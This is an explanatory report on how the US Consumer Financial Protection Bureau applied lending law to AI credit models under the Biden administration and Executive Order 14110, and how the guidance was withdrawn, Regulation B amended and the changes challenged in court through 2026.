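# The CFPB in Biden-era AI governance and under Executive Order 14110

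## How the CFPB applied existing law to AI

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces US federal rules on consumer finance, including mortgages, credit cards, debt collection and credit reports. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis, and placed it within the Federal Reserve System. According to the CFPB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026), a single director runs the bureau for a five-year term, and most of its money comes from the Federal Reserve's earnings.

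The bureau writes binding regulations, examines large banks and many nonbank lenders, and investigates and sues firms. Banking regulators, rather than the bureau, handle enforcement for banks and credit unions with $10 billion or less in assets. State attorneys general can also enforce much of the law the bureau enforces.

Federal AI policy relied on agencies like the CFPB because Congress had passed no statute regulating how private companies use AI. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, included the principle that people should get an explanation when an automated system makes a decision about them, but it was not binding. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, was also voluntary. Any enforceable duty on lenders therefore had to come from existing law.

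Credit was a natural place to apply existing law to AI because lenders had used statistical scoring for decades and lending rules already covered it by name. The CFPB issued its first guidance on AI credit models in May 2022, seventeen months before President Biden's Executive Order 14110 encouraged the bureau to use its powers in this area.

### Three laws and what each can reach

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which the bureau implements through Regulation B, forbids lenders to discriminate because of characteristics such as race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. The ban covers every aspect of a credit transaction, including servicing and debt collection, so it can apply both to a model that approves loans and to software that decides what help a struggling borrower gets. Until July 2026, Regulation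 B also recognised disparate impact, under which a neutral practice could be discriminatory because of its unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. An amendment removed that provision, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). ECOA also requires lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions, and most of the bureau's work on AI grew out of that requirement.

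The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs consumer reports, such as credit files and tenant screening reports. It applies to the companies that compile data and scores as well as those that use them. In an August 2024 letter to the Treasury, the CFPB said that vendors that use machine learning to give each consumer a fraud-risk score typically have to follow the FCRA, because these scores help determine who gets a financial product.

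The FCRA has its own notice requirement, which applies to landlords, employers and insurers as well as creditors, whereas ECOA's binds only creditors. Any of them must send a notice when they turn someone down because of a consumer report. If a credit score played a part, the notice must include the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. A lender can't reuse those factors to satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and ECOA requires reasons for the decision. For example, if a lender's own model rejects someone because of their occupation, a credit score factor such as "balances too high" would not explain the refusal.

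The third law is the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in the Consumer Financial Protection Act, the part of Dodd-Frank that set up the bureau. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. Agencies and courts consider a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of the consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company.

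This tool has the widest reach of the three because it doesn't depend on a loan refusal or on discrimination, but it is also the vaguest. The CFPB had it in mind for customer-service chatbots, some built on large language models, which it said could give customers wrong information, fail to resolve disputes and put private data at risk. In July 2026 the bureau was still considering whether to clarify the wording, with a first step due that November, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026).

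### The duty to give reasons

A lender takes adverse action when it refuses an application, closes an account or worsens its terms, or declines to raise a credit limit. It must then give the applicant an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or explains how to obtain them. Regulation B requires the lender to state its principal reasons specifically, so saying that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score is not enough.

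Congress added the duty in 1976 because a lender that knows it must explain its decisions has less room to discriminate, and because an applicant who learns the reason for a decision can correct an error or improve their credit.

A traditional scorecard makes the reasons for a denial easy to find. It awards points for each factor, such as years in the same job or unused credit, and adds them up. The lender then identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a reference group. The official interpretations that accompany Regulation B allow lenders to use applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark as that group.

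Many machine-learning models have no such column of points. The effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so the lender has to estimate each input's contribution afterwards, using a technique separate from the model. A common one, Shapley values, averages how much the prediction changes when an input is added to each possible combination of the other inputs. Two techniques can rank the reasons for the same decision differently.

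The CFPB issues guidance documents called circulars to tell the agencies that enforce consumer finance law how it interprets that law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender must give specific reasons for an adverse credit decision even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. The bureau wrote that a lender's failure to understand its own methods was "not a cognizable defense".

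The CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a model that leaves it unable to state accurate reasons, so the disclosure rule also limited which models a lender could choose. In a footnote, the CFPB added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

The bureau took its main example from the official interpretations. A lender whose system marks applicants down for the age of their car must disclose "age of automobile" as the reason, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted.

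According to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*, the bureau gave no analysis in 2022 of how lenders using complex models could comply, and tried to provide it in 2023.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit, and many lenders tick the boxes. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (19 September 2023), the CFPB said that a ticked box is sufficient only if it states the real and specific reason. If none of the boxes fits, the lender has to change the form or write the reason in under "other". Under an example already in Regulation B, a lender that considers only references from banks should give "insufficient bank references" as its reason, because the form's "insufficient credit references" is too broad.

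Two further examples dealt with the kind of data that newer models take in:

- An algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not do, even if the lender believes that profession matters because of what it says about future earnings.
- A lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy. "Purchasing history" would probably not do either. The lender would likely have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods.

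The second had a precedent in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that CompuCredit, a credit card company, had reduced customers' credit lines for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. The CFPB also warned that naming a factor does not make it lawful to use, since a model that relies on it may still discriminate.

The second circular explained much about what counts as an honest reason, but it named no acceptable explanation technique and set no standard of accuracy. The bureau's examiners nonetheless reported that car lenders had not validated whether their method of selecting reasons produced accurate results, according to Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review*. They also raised the risk that some of the many input variables acted as proxies for characteristics that ECOA bars lenders from considering, such as race.

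### The case for treating AI like anything else

The bureau defended this approach most fully in its August 2024 letter to the Treasury, which had asked for comments on AI in finance. The bureau's general counsel, Seth Frotman, and chief technologist, Erie Meyer, signed the letter. They quoted Rohit Chopra, then the bureau's director, as saying that existing laws contain no "fancy new technology" exemption, and they wrote that a firm that cannot use a technology lawfully should not use it.

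Part of the bureau's argument rests on what Congress instructed regulators to do and is hard to dispute, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors whatever they use to reach a decision. The bureau went further when it argued that the choice to use an algorithm can itself be a policy that produces illegal bias. It cited a 2023 ruling in a suit against the insurer State Farm, which offers modest support because the case concerned insurance and the judge was deciding whether the claim could proceed.

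The CFPB also made an economic argument against what it described as an "Uber" model of finance, in which a firm offers a service without complying with the law and waits for the legal system to catch up. If regulators tolerate this, a firm can gain more from evading a rule than from building a better product. The bureau argued that if regulators enforce the same rules against everyone, firms put their money into price and quality instead.

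Under earlier leadership, the CFPB had tried issuing no-action letters, in which it promised not to take action against a particular firm over a particular product, and running a "sandbox", in which approved firms could test products with some legal protection. The letter to the Treasury described both as failures. Some approvals had waived, or purported to waive, protections enacted by Congress, including those against discrimination. The approvals also tended to favour a single company, and some recipients advertised them as official endorsements.

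These programmes had real defects, but a regulator could design better ones. The bureau seems to have come to agree, because in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published new policy statements on both no-action letters and sandbox approvals. The letter also offered no measurements to show that equal enforcement leads to more innovation, and based that claim on reasoning about incentives.

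### The case against governing by circular

FedFin, a Washington firm that analyses financial regulation, objected within days of the first circular. Its *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* called the circular a landmark and part of a run of "novel rulings that preclude public notice and comment". It also noted that a lender would be responsible for adverse-action notices even if another company had supplied the model.

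The complaint about procedure is based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them before it imposes a new duty. An agency may skip those steps for a general statement of policy, because such a statement is not binding. The CFPB classified its circulars as general statements of policy and wrote in them that they imposed no legal requirements. Critics had reason to doubt that this reassured banks much, because the CFPB also examines them and few compliance officers will tell an examiner that a circular is only advice.

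The objection that the circulars created new duties is stronger for some passages than for others. Most of Circular 2022-03 repeats a regulation and commentary that had already gone through public comment. Its conclusion that opacity does not excuse a creditor from giving accurate reasons follows closely from that text, and it would be hard to read Regulation B any other way. The objection has force against the shopping and profession examples in Circular 2023-03, because they settle how much detail is enough, which the regulation leaves to judgement.

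Lenders also faced uncertainty, because the bureau hedged its own examples with "likely" and they had no way to know in advance whether an examiner would accept their explanation technique. The cautious response is to keep the old scorecard, which hurts applicants whom it undervalues. The bureau's first no-action letter, in 2017, went to Upstart, an online lender whose model used education and work history alongside the usual credit data. In 2019 the bureau reported that, in Upstart's own testing, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. Those figures show what a lender might give up by keeping an older model, but not that the circulars, which came later, led any lender to do so.

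### The withdrawal of May 2025

After the change of administration, the bureau adopted its critics' view. On 11 April 2025 Russell Vought, the acting director, ordered a review of all of the bureau's guidance. On 12 May the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 documents, some dating from 2011. They included both AI circulars, a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring, and the four-month-old policies on no-action letters and sandboxes.

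Vought gave three reasons for the withdrawal. First, the bureau would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and leaving the old documents in force during the review would prolong those burdens. Second, the bureau had less need for interpretations because it was reducing its enforcement to what statute required, given that other federal agencies and the states did overlapping work. Third, guidance is not binding, so nobody could claim that their reliance on the documents deserved protection. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", and the bureau might reinstate some documents.

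The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which publishes treatises for lawyers who represent borrowers, told them to keep using the withdrawn documents. It argued mainly that the bureau had objected to guidance as such, not to the content of any particular document. Withdrawal did not make the reasoning in a circular less persuasive. In any case, since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges have looked for the best reading of a statute themselves rather than deferring to the agency, though they may use its analysis as an aid.

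This is right about the AI circulars but somewhat overstated about the notice as a whole. Vought wrote that much of the guidance contradicted the statutes, and he faulted two documents by name, one on fees for account information and one on wage advances. Neither concerned AI. The notice contains no argument about whether a lender may use the opacity of its model as an excuse.

### What still binds lenders

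Withdrawing the circulars did not change ECOA, the FCRA or Regulation B. Regulation B was amended in July 2026, but the three amendments that Cooley lists concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the notice duty. Sorting the bureau's propositions by source shows how much of the circulars' content did not depend on the circulars themselves.

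| Proposition | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A refused applicant is entitled to specific, principal reasons | ECOA and Regulation B | In force |
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason | Regulation B | In force |
| The reason must be a factor the system actually scored, however odd ("age of automobile") | Official interpretations | In force |
| Ticking the nearest box on the sample form is not enough | Regulation B, Appendix C | In force |
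| A model's opacity is no defence | Circular 2022-03 | Guidance withdrawn; the rules it rests on remain |
| The lender must be able to validate after-the-fact explanations | Circular 2022-03, in a footnote | Guidance withdrawn |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | Circular 2023-03 | Guidance withdrawn |

The bigger change is that the bureau is now less likely to check compliance. The CFPB reported in April 2026 that it was cutting examinations by at least half and had closed 66 of 80 open ones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had dropped at least half of its enforcement actions and moved to dismiss 88% of its staff, though litigation has held up the dismissals, according to Banking Dive (2026). State officials and the banking regulators can still act. Applicants can also sue under ECOA for up to five years,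 so a refusal today could reach court under a different administration.

The CFPB's *Fair lending* page describes continuing checks on whether banks comply with the adverse action notice rules, as part of a campaign against "debanking", the refusal of service to customers for their political or religious beliefs. The page does not mention AI, but a bank whose model closes an account would have the same duty to explain the decision.

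One report of newer guidance looks like a mistake. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, told mortgage lenders that the bureau had issued a "Circular 2026-03" on AI models that May. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page listed no such document among its latest titles in early December 2026, and a new circular would be unusual given the policy of avoiding guidance. The contents Liput describes closely match those of Circular 2022-03, so a confusion of dates is the most likely explanation.

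A future director could restore the circulars as quickly as Vought removed them, since neither step requires public comment. That may change, because the bureau's July 2026 agenda included a regulation on how it issues guidance, with a proposal due in September. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor noted that such procedures could constrain later administrations.

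## What Executive Order 14110 asked of the CFPB and what followed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It set out his administration's AI policy and gave federal departments tasks and deadlines on subjects from the security of powerful models to housing and hiring. An executive order directs the government rather than private companies, so it could change a lender's duties only if an agency then used its own legal powers. The CFPB held many of those powers in consumer credit, and Biden encouraged it to act but did not order it to.

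### "Shall" and "is encouraged to"

The distinction comes from section 3(a) of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The section excludes independent regulatory agencies from the term "agency", using the list in 44 U.S.C. 3502(5), which includes the CFPB. Congress creates such agencies to have some independence from the White House, and presidents have usually asked them to act rather than ordered them to.

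Under Section 7.3(c), the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) "shall" issue guidance on tenant screening and advertising within 180 days, while the CFPB's director, in the same sentence, "is encouraged to" do so. Commentary that describes the order as requiring the CFPB to act is therefore wrong. Section 7.3(b), on testing credit models, is weaker still. In it, Biden encouraged the director to consider using the bureau's powers, as the director deemed appropriate, to require tests where possible. The director could fully meet that request by considering the idea, even without requiring any tests.

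The softer verb probably made little difference to how hard the bureau worked on AI. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down the provision that let a president remove the bureau's director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Biden could therefore have dismissed Rohit Chopra for ignoring the order, but he had little reason to, since he had appointed Chopra, who had begun applying lending law to AI more than a year before the order. President Trump used the power to dismiss Chopra on 1 February 2025, about twenty months before Chopra's term was due to end. The verb mattered more for accountability, because only HUD was bound by a deadline.

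### How the bureau answered each request

Much of what the bureau could show in response to the order was work it had started beforehand.

| Request | What the CFPB did | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3(b)(i): consider requiring lenders to test underwriting models for bias or disparities | No general requirement; examiners told individual lenders to test and to look for fairer models | Findings published January 2025 | Bureau no longer uses disparate impact in examinations or enforcement |
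| 7.3(b)(ii): consider the same for automated home valuation | Joined five other agencies in a rule that Congress had required in 2010 | Proposed June 2023, adopted mid-2024 | Rule took effect October 2025 |
| 7.3(c)(i): guidance on tenant screening within 180 days | Advisory opinion on the accuracy of background reports | January 2024 | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| 7.3(c)(ii): guidance on algorithmic advertising of housing and credit within 180 days | Apparently nothing new; an earlier interpretive rule covered some digital marketers | August 2022 | Withdrawn May 2025 |
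| 8(a): consider new rules, or clarify how existing ones apply to AI | Two circulars before the order; a circular on hiring scores and the letter to the Treasury after it | May 2022 to October 2024 | Circulars withdrawn May 2025 |
| 7.1(a)(ii): join a Justice Department meeting of civil rights offices | Had already issued a joint statement on automated systems with other agencies | Statement April 2023; meeting January 2024 | Order revoked |

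HUD and the CFPB differed most on tenant screening and advertising. HUD announced two guidance documents on 2 May 2024 as its response to the order. The screening guidance, dated two days after the deadline, explains how the Fair Housing Act applies to the credit, eviction and criminal records in a tenant's report, according to NCLC's *New Guidance Suggests Remedies for Tenant Screening Practices*.

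HUD recommended that advertisers check the make-up of the customer lists they give to platforms and monitor the results of their campaigns, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Issues Guidance on Applicability of the Fair Housing Act* (2024). A platform's "mirror audience" tool looks for other users who resemble the people on these lists, so a landlord whose past tenants were mostly white may end up advertising mostly to white people without choosing race as a criterion.

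HUD's documents dealt with the Fair Housing Act. Biden had also asked about the FCRA, ECOA and the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which were for the CFPB to explain. The bureau came closest on tenant screening, where it issued an advisory opinion telling background-check companies to keep duplicate, sealed and expunged records out of their reports. The opinion addresses accuracy, but Biden had asked about discriminatory outcomes, and a landlord can discriminate using accurate records. On advertising, the bureau seems to have published no counterpart to HUD's document. Under its earlier 2022 interpretive rule, technology firms that help choose which consumers see a financial company's ads can be subject to the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which partly answers how the law applies to advertising.

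Section 8(a) was easier to satisfy because it invited independent regulators to clarify rules they already had, particularly on checking AI bought from other companies and on firms' ability to explain their models. The bureau's circulars had covered explaining models before Biden signed the order. Its letter to the Treasury touched on AI bought from other companies in the passage on vendors' fraud scores.

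### What examiners found in lenders' models

The bureau did its most substantial new work on the testing of credit models. The legal basis was disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test". Until July 2026, a lender could defend a practice with unequal effects if the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. For a lender using a scoring model, those means would be a less discriminatory alternative, which is a different model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with smaller disparities between groups.

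Software makes such alternatives much easier to find. The lender first measures approvals and prices by group. Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race outside mortgages, so they usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. In one common method, the lender then retrains the model to minimise a combined quantity:

prediction error + λ × disparity

λ sets how much weight the disparity gets. A value of zero gives an ordinary model, and raising it produces a series of models with smaller disparities and, usually, somewhat lower accuracy.

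In a hypothetical example, the original model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. Another model in the series approves 59% and 47%, a ratio of about 0.80, and predicts defaults almost as well. Under the effects test, a lender would have needed a good reason to keep the original model.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special edition on advanced technologies, describes examinations of credit card lenders in which bureau staff found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse approval and pricing outcomes than white applicants. Certain scoring models contributed to these disparities. Staff used open-source "debiasing" software to build alternative models, keeping the lenders' credit strategy and machine learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully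 while predicting about as well.

The card lenders had not adequately searched for alternatives themselves. Examiners told them to test for disparities, document the business need each model served, set benchmarks for judging whether it met that need, and record how any alternative affected accuracy.

Some car lenders used models with more than a thousand input variables, many from outside traditional credit data. They had no process for adequately reviewing these variables for proxies and other fair lending risks before selecting them. They kept any variable that seemed to add accuracy, without measuring how much. Examiners told the lenders to review each variable's relation to creditworthiness before using it, and to validate the method they used to choose the reasons given in refusal notices.

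The count of a thousand variables is the only figure the bureau published. It did not quantify the disparities, how much the alternatives reduced them, or any loss of accuracy. It also wrote "institutions" in the plural to protect their anonymity, so a finding may concern a single lender. The claim that fairer models were available is plausible, but outsiders can't check it or tell how common the problem was.

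### Examinations in place of a rule

Critics say the bureau never made any of this a general requirement, or even issued guidance on how to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Groups Call on CFPB to Protect Consumers from Discriminatory Algorithms* asked the bureau to explain which techniques to use, how often to search, how to measure fairness, and when an alternative counts as viable.

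Some in industry joined consumer groups in supporting the searches. The *Joint Letter on Fair Lending and the Executive Order on AI*, which the National Community Reinvestment Coalition wrote with an industry council, argued that AI made the searches efficient and that ECOA and the Fair Housing Act already required them. Upstart, an online lender, hosts a copy of the letter.

The bureau arguably pursued the same end through examinations. In its June 2024 report on fair lending in 2023, the bureau wrote that good testing included searching for alternatives and that its examiners would "continue to explore" debiasing software, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFPB Highlights Agency Efforts on Fair Lending in 2023*. The lawyers on *The FinReg Frontier*, a podcast from the law firm Troutman, date the first official statement of this expectation to a comment letter. If they mean the August 2024 letter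 to the Treasury, the June report came earlier.

The reply is partly fair. Examiners work on a lender's actual model and can press for changes without a lawsuit, and Consumer Reports had suggested *Supervisory Highlights* as a place to share good practice. But competitors learn little from a direction to one lender, and the bureau left each lender to set its own benchmarks. It therefore avoided the hardest question, how much accuracy a lender must give up for a smaller disparity.

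Lenders also had a legal concern that using race to adjust a model might itself look like intentional discrimination. Guidance could have addressed this, but the bureau published its findings on 17 January 2025, the last Friday of the Biden administration, when it no longer had time to write any.

A regulation might not have lasted, though. The effects test had been in Regulation B since 1977, and the bureau later removed it a little over five months after proposing to do so.

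### From the order's revocation to the Regulation B rule

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order had imposed no duties on lenders, so revoking it did not relieve them of any.

Trump's order of 23 April 2025 on disparate impact, Executive Order 14281, had a much larger effect on AI lending. In it, he made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and wrote that the heads of several agencies, explicitly including the CFPB's director, "shall" review their pending cases that relied on it. Despite its independent status, the bureau cited the order as part of the background in the final rule that followed, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

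The bureau proposed the rule on 13 November 2025, allowed 32 days for comments and received about 64,500. Most opposed the rule, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The bureau adopted it as proposed and published it on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

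The bureau expected lenders to save on compliance and face less legal risk, but it had no data to quantify either. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a procedural review for Congress, also reports that the bureau conceded some consumers might have weaker legal protection or face greater barriers to credit.

### Whether ECOA covers unequal effects

The bureau bases its argument on the wording of the statute. ECOA forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, but the bureau argues that those laws contain language about effects that ECOA lacks. The employment law, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers conduct that would "otherwise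 make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

The bureau does not deny that the legislative history supports the opposite reading. It quotes the Senate committee report on the 1976 Act, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices and should take *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Court's 1971 employment decision, as a guide. It acknowledges that a House report is similar. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original Regulation B, relied on that history alone when it adopted the effects test. The dispute is therefore largely about how much weight to give a committee's explanation when the statute's text does not address the question.

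In response, NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues for the consumer side that "on the basis of" can itself support disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court read similar words that way in *Griggs* and Congress wrote ECOA with *Griggs* in mind. It also cites fifty years of agreement, noting that the Justice Department, HUD, the Treasury and several financial regulators accepted the effects test in 1994 and that Congress has amended ECOA repeatedly without rejecting it.

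The argument from wording is weaker than the argument from long acceptance, because *Griggs* rested on the clause of the employment law that mentions adverse effects. When the Court upheld disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on the fact that Congress had amended that law knowing that appeals courts allowed such claims. But the Court could also point to effects language in the Fair Housing Act, which ECOA lacks.

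After *Loper Bright*, neither the old regulation nor the new one will decide the question. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that it will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. A ruling for the bureau seems more likely than not, given how much weight that majority puts on text.

### What the rule changes for credit models and advertising

The new official interpretations still prohibit neutral criteria that act as proxies for race or another protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour a group. A machine-learning model can arrive at a proxy unintentionally, because the training process keeps whatever helps to predict repayment. Such unintended proxies were part of the examiners' concern about the car lenders' thousand-variable models, but they do not violate ECOA on the bureau's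 current reading.

Other laws fill the gap unevenly. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, although HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on them. Applicants for credit cards and car loans, the two markets in the bureau's January 2025 report, depend on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that an unjustified disparate impact may be illegal there. National lenders therefore still have a reason to look for less discriminatory models.

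The rule also affects algorithmic advertising. Regulation B used to bar lenders from discouraging applications because of a protected characteristic, and its official interpretations applied this to "acts or practices" as well as statements. The ban now covers only statements, including images, that a lender knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect refusal or worse terms because of such a characteristic. Encouraging one group does not count as discouraging people outside the lender's intended audience. This settles, in lenders' favour, much of what Biden had wanted the CFPB to explain about targeted credit ads. NCLC predicts more "digital redlining" as a result, with lenders showing their best products to selected groups. The Fair Housing Act still applies to housing ads.

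### The lawsuits

Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued the bureau in federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026. Two fair lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, joined them. The consultancies stand to lose business if lenders stop testing their models.

According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the bureau exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures, and that the way Russell Vought became acting director makes the rule invalid in any case. A win on procedure or on Vought's appointment could bring back the effects test without settling whether ECOA supports it. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Judge Beryl Howell set a timetable for written arguments that runs to 12 January 2027.

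A second suit followed on 29 October 2026 in federal court in Massachusetts. Lawyers from the Legal Defense Fund and NCLC represent the plaintiffs, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court had ruled by early December 2026, and the amended Regulation B remained in force.

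## How the CFPB shared the work with the FTC, the Justice Department and the banking regulators

The CFPB always shared oversight of lending with other agencies. Dodd-Frank gave it consumer protection powers that seven other regulators had held, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)*, but left the supervision of smaller banks with the agencies that already did it. The chance that a regulator would look at a lender's AI model therefore depended heavily on the kind of lender.

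### Who can reach which lender

Four federal agencies supervise banks and credit unions, mainly to keep them solvent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of state-chartered banks with state officials, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions. These agencies also enforce consumer law at banks with $10 billion or less in assets, which must follow the CFPB's rules even though the bureau doesn't enforce them there (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The bureau examines larger banks.

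Whether the CFPB can examine a lender without a bank charter depends more on the lender's product than its size. The CFPB can examine mortgage companies, payday lenders and private student lenders of any size. In other markets, it can examine the larger firms, but only after writing a rule that defines which firms count as larger. The CFPB's *What is nonbank supervision* lists such rules for consumer reporting, debt collection, student and auto loans, and international money transfers.

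That list doesn't include ordinary personal loans. Before examining a company that makes them, the bureau must have reasonable cause to believe the company poses a risk to consumers, and must give it notice and a chance to respond. The bureau proposed narrowing this power in 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB proposes to narrow risk based supervision*.

The FTC can enforce consumer finance laws against nonbank lenders but generally can't write rules under them, according to Mondaq's *Understanding how the FTC can enforce against financial institutions*. It also can't examine lenders, as the law firm Skadden (2013) noted, so it has to learn of problems from complaints, whistleblowers or its own investigations.

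ECOA requires the CFPB and the banking regulators to refer a lender to the Justice Department when they have reason to believe that the lender has a pattern or practice of illegally denying or discouraging applications. The department can then sue or return the matter to the agency that referred it. It can also bring such a case without a referral.

Suppose a vendor sells the same credit model to a national bank with $200 billion in assets, a state-chartered community bank with $2 billion, and an online company that makes personal loans. The model produces inaccurate reasons for denying credit, so all three lenders violate Regulation B.

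| | Large national bank | Community bank | Online personal lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines it under ECOA | CFPB | FDIC or Federal Reserve | CFPB, only after finding a risk to consumers |
| Which federal agency can act on the inaccurate reasons | CFPB, with the OCC as backup | FDIC or Federal Reserve | CFPB or FTC |
| Who checks that the model is financially sound | OCC | FDIC or Federal Reserve, and the state | No federal banking regulator |

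At the large bank, a CFPB examiner can ask for the model, test whether the stated reasons match its decisions and tell the bank to fix it, all without a lawsuit. The community bank's examiner can do the same but may know less about machine learning. State officials supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group recently published questions, document requests and risk tiers to help them examine AI, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

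The online lender could use the model for years before any federal official examined it. A refused applicant sees only one decision and may be unable to tell that the stated reason is wrong. Even if examiners found the fault at one of the banks, that wouldn't necessarily help, because examination findings are confidential. The best chance of a wider fix is for the bureau to trace the fault to the vendor, since it has some authority over companies that provide important services to lenders.

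When Russell Vought withdrew the bureau's guidance in May 2025, the CFPB said its enforcement overlapped with that of the FTC, the Justice Department and the financial regulators. That is a fair description of lawsuits against nonbanks, but Dodd-Frank gives the bureau the exclusive power to examine the largest banks under ECOA and most other consumer finance laws. If the OCC sees a violation at one of these banks, it must recommend action to the bureau and wait 120 days before bringing a case itself. The bureau's cuts to examinations therefore leave the biggest gap at the lenders with the most customers.

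### The joint statement of April 2023

On 25 April 2023 the CFPB, the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, jointly pledged to apply their existing powers to AI. *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke et al.) says that these powers cover new technologies just as they cover other practices.

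The agencies used the term "automated systems" for software and algorithmic processes, including AI, "used to automate workflows and help people complete tasks or make decisions". That definition is broad enough to include a points-based scorecard from the 1980s. This was sensible because a lender could not avoid scrutiny by arguing that its software wasn't AI.

The officials described three sources of possible discrimination:

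- **Data.** A dataset may be unrepresentative, contain errors or carry over past bias. A system may also pick up data that correlates with a protected characteristic such as race.
- **Opacity.** Sometimes even the developer can't see how a system works, which makes it hard for anyone to know whether it is fair.
- **Design and use.** A developer may misunderstand who will use the system, in what setting, or what procedure it will replace. A credit model built on salaried city workers might misjudge farmers with seasonal incomes, for example.

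Opacity is an odd item in this list, because it hides discrimination more than it causes it. But the bureau had done more work on opacity than on the other problems, and the officials cited its 2022 circular.

The FTC arguably gave the strongest warning, that using an automated tool with discriminatory impacts may violate the FTC Act, its general law on unfair and deceptive practices. It had also made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. Losing a model this way could do more harm than a fine to a company that has spent heavily on it. The CFPB used the announcement to invite engineers and data scientists to report illegal uses of the systems they worked on.

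The statement ends with a note that it creates no new rights or obligations and is not enforceable. It also contains no common test for bias and no way to decide which agency would take a case. Its practical value was to warn companies that four agencies were interested in the same problem.

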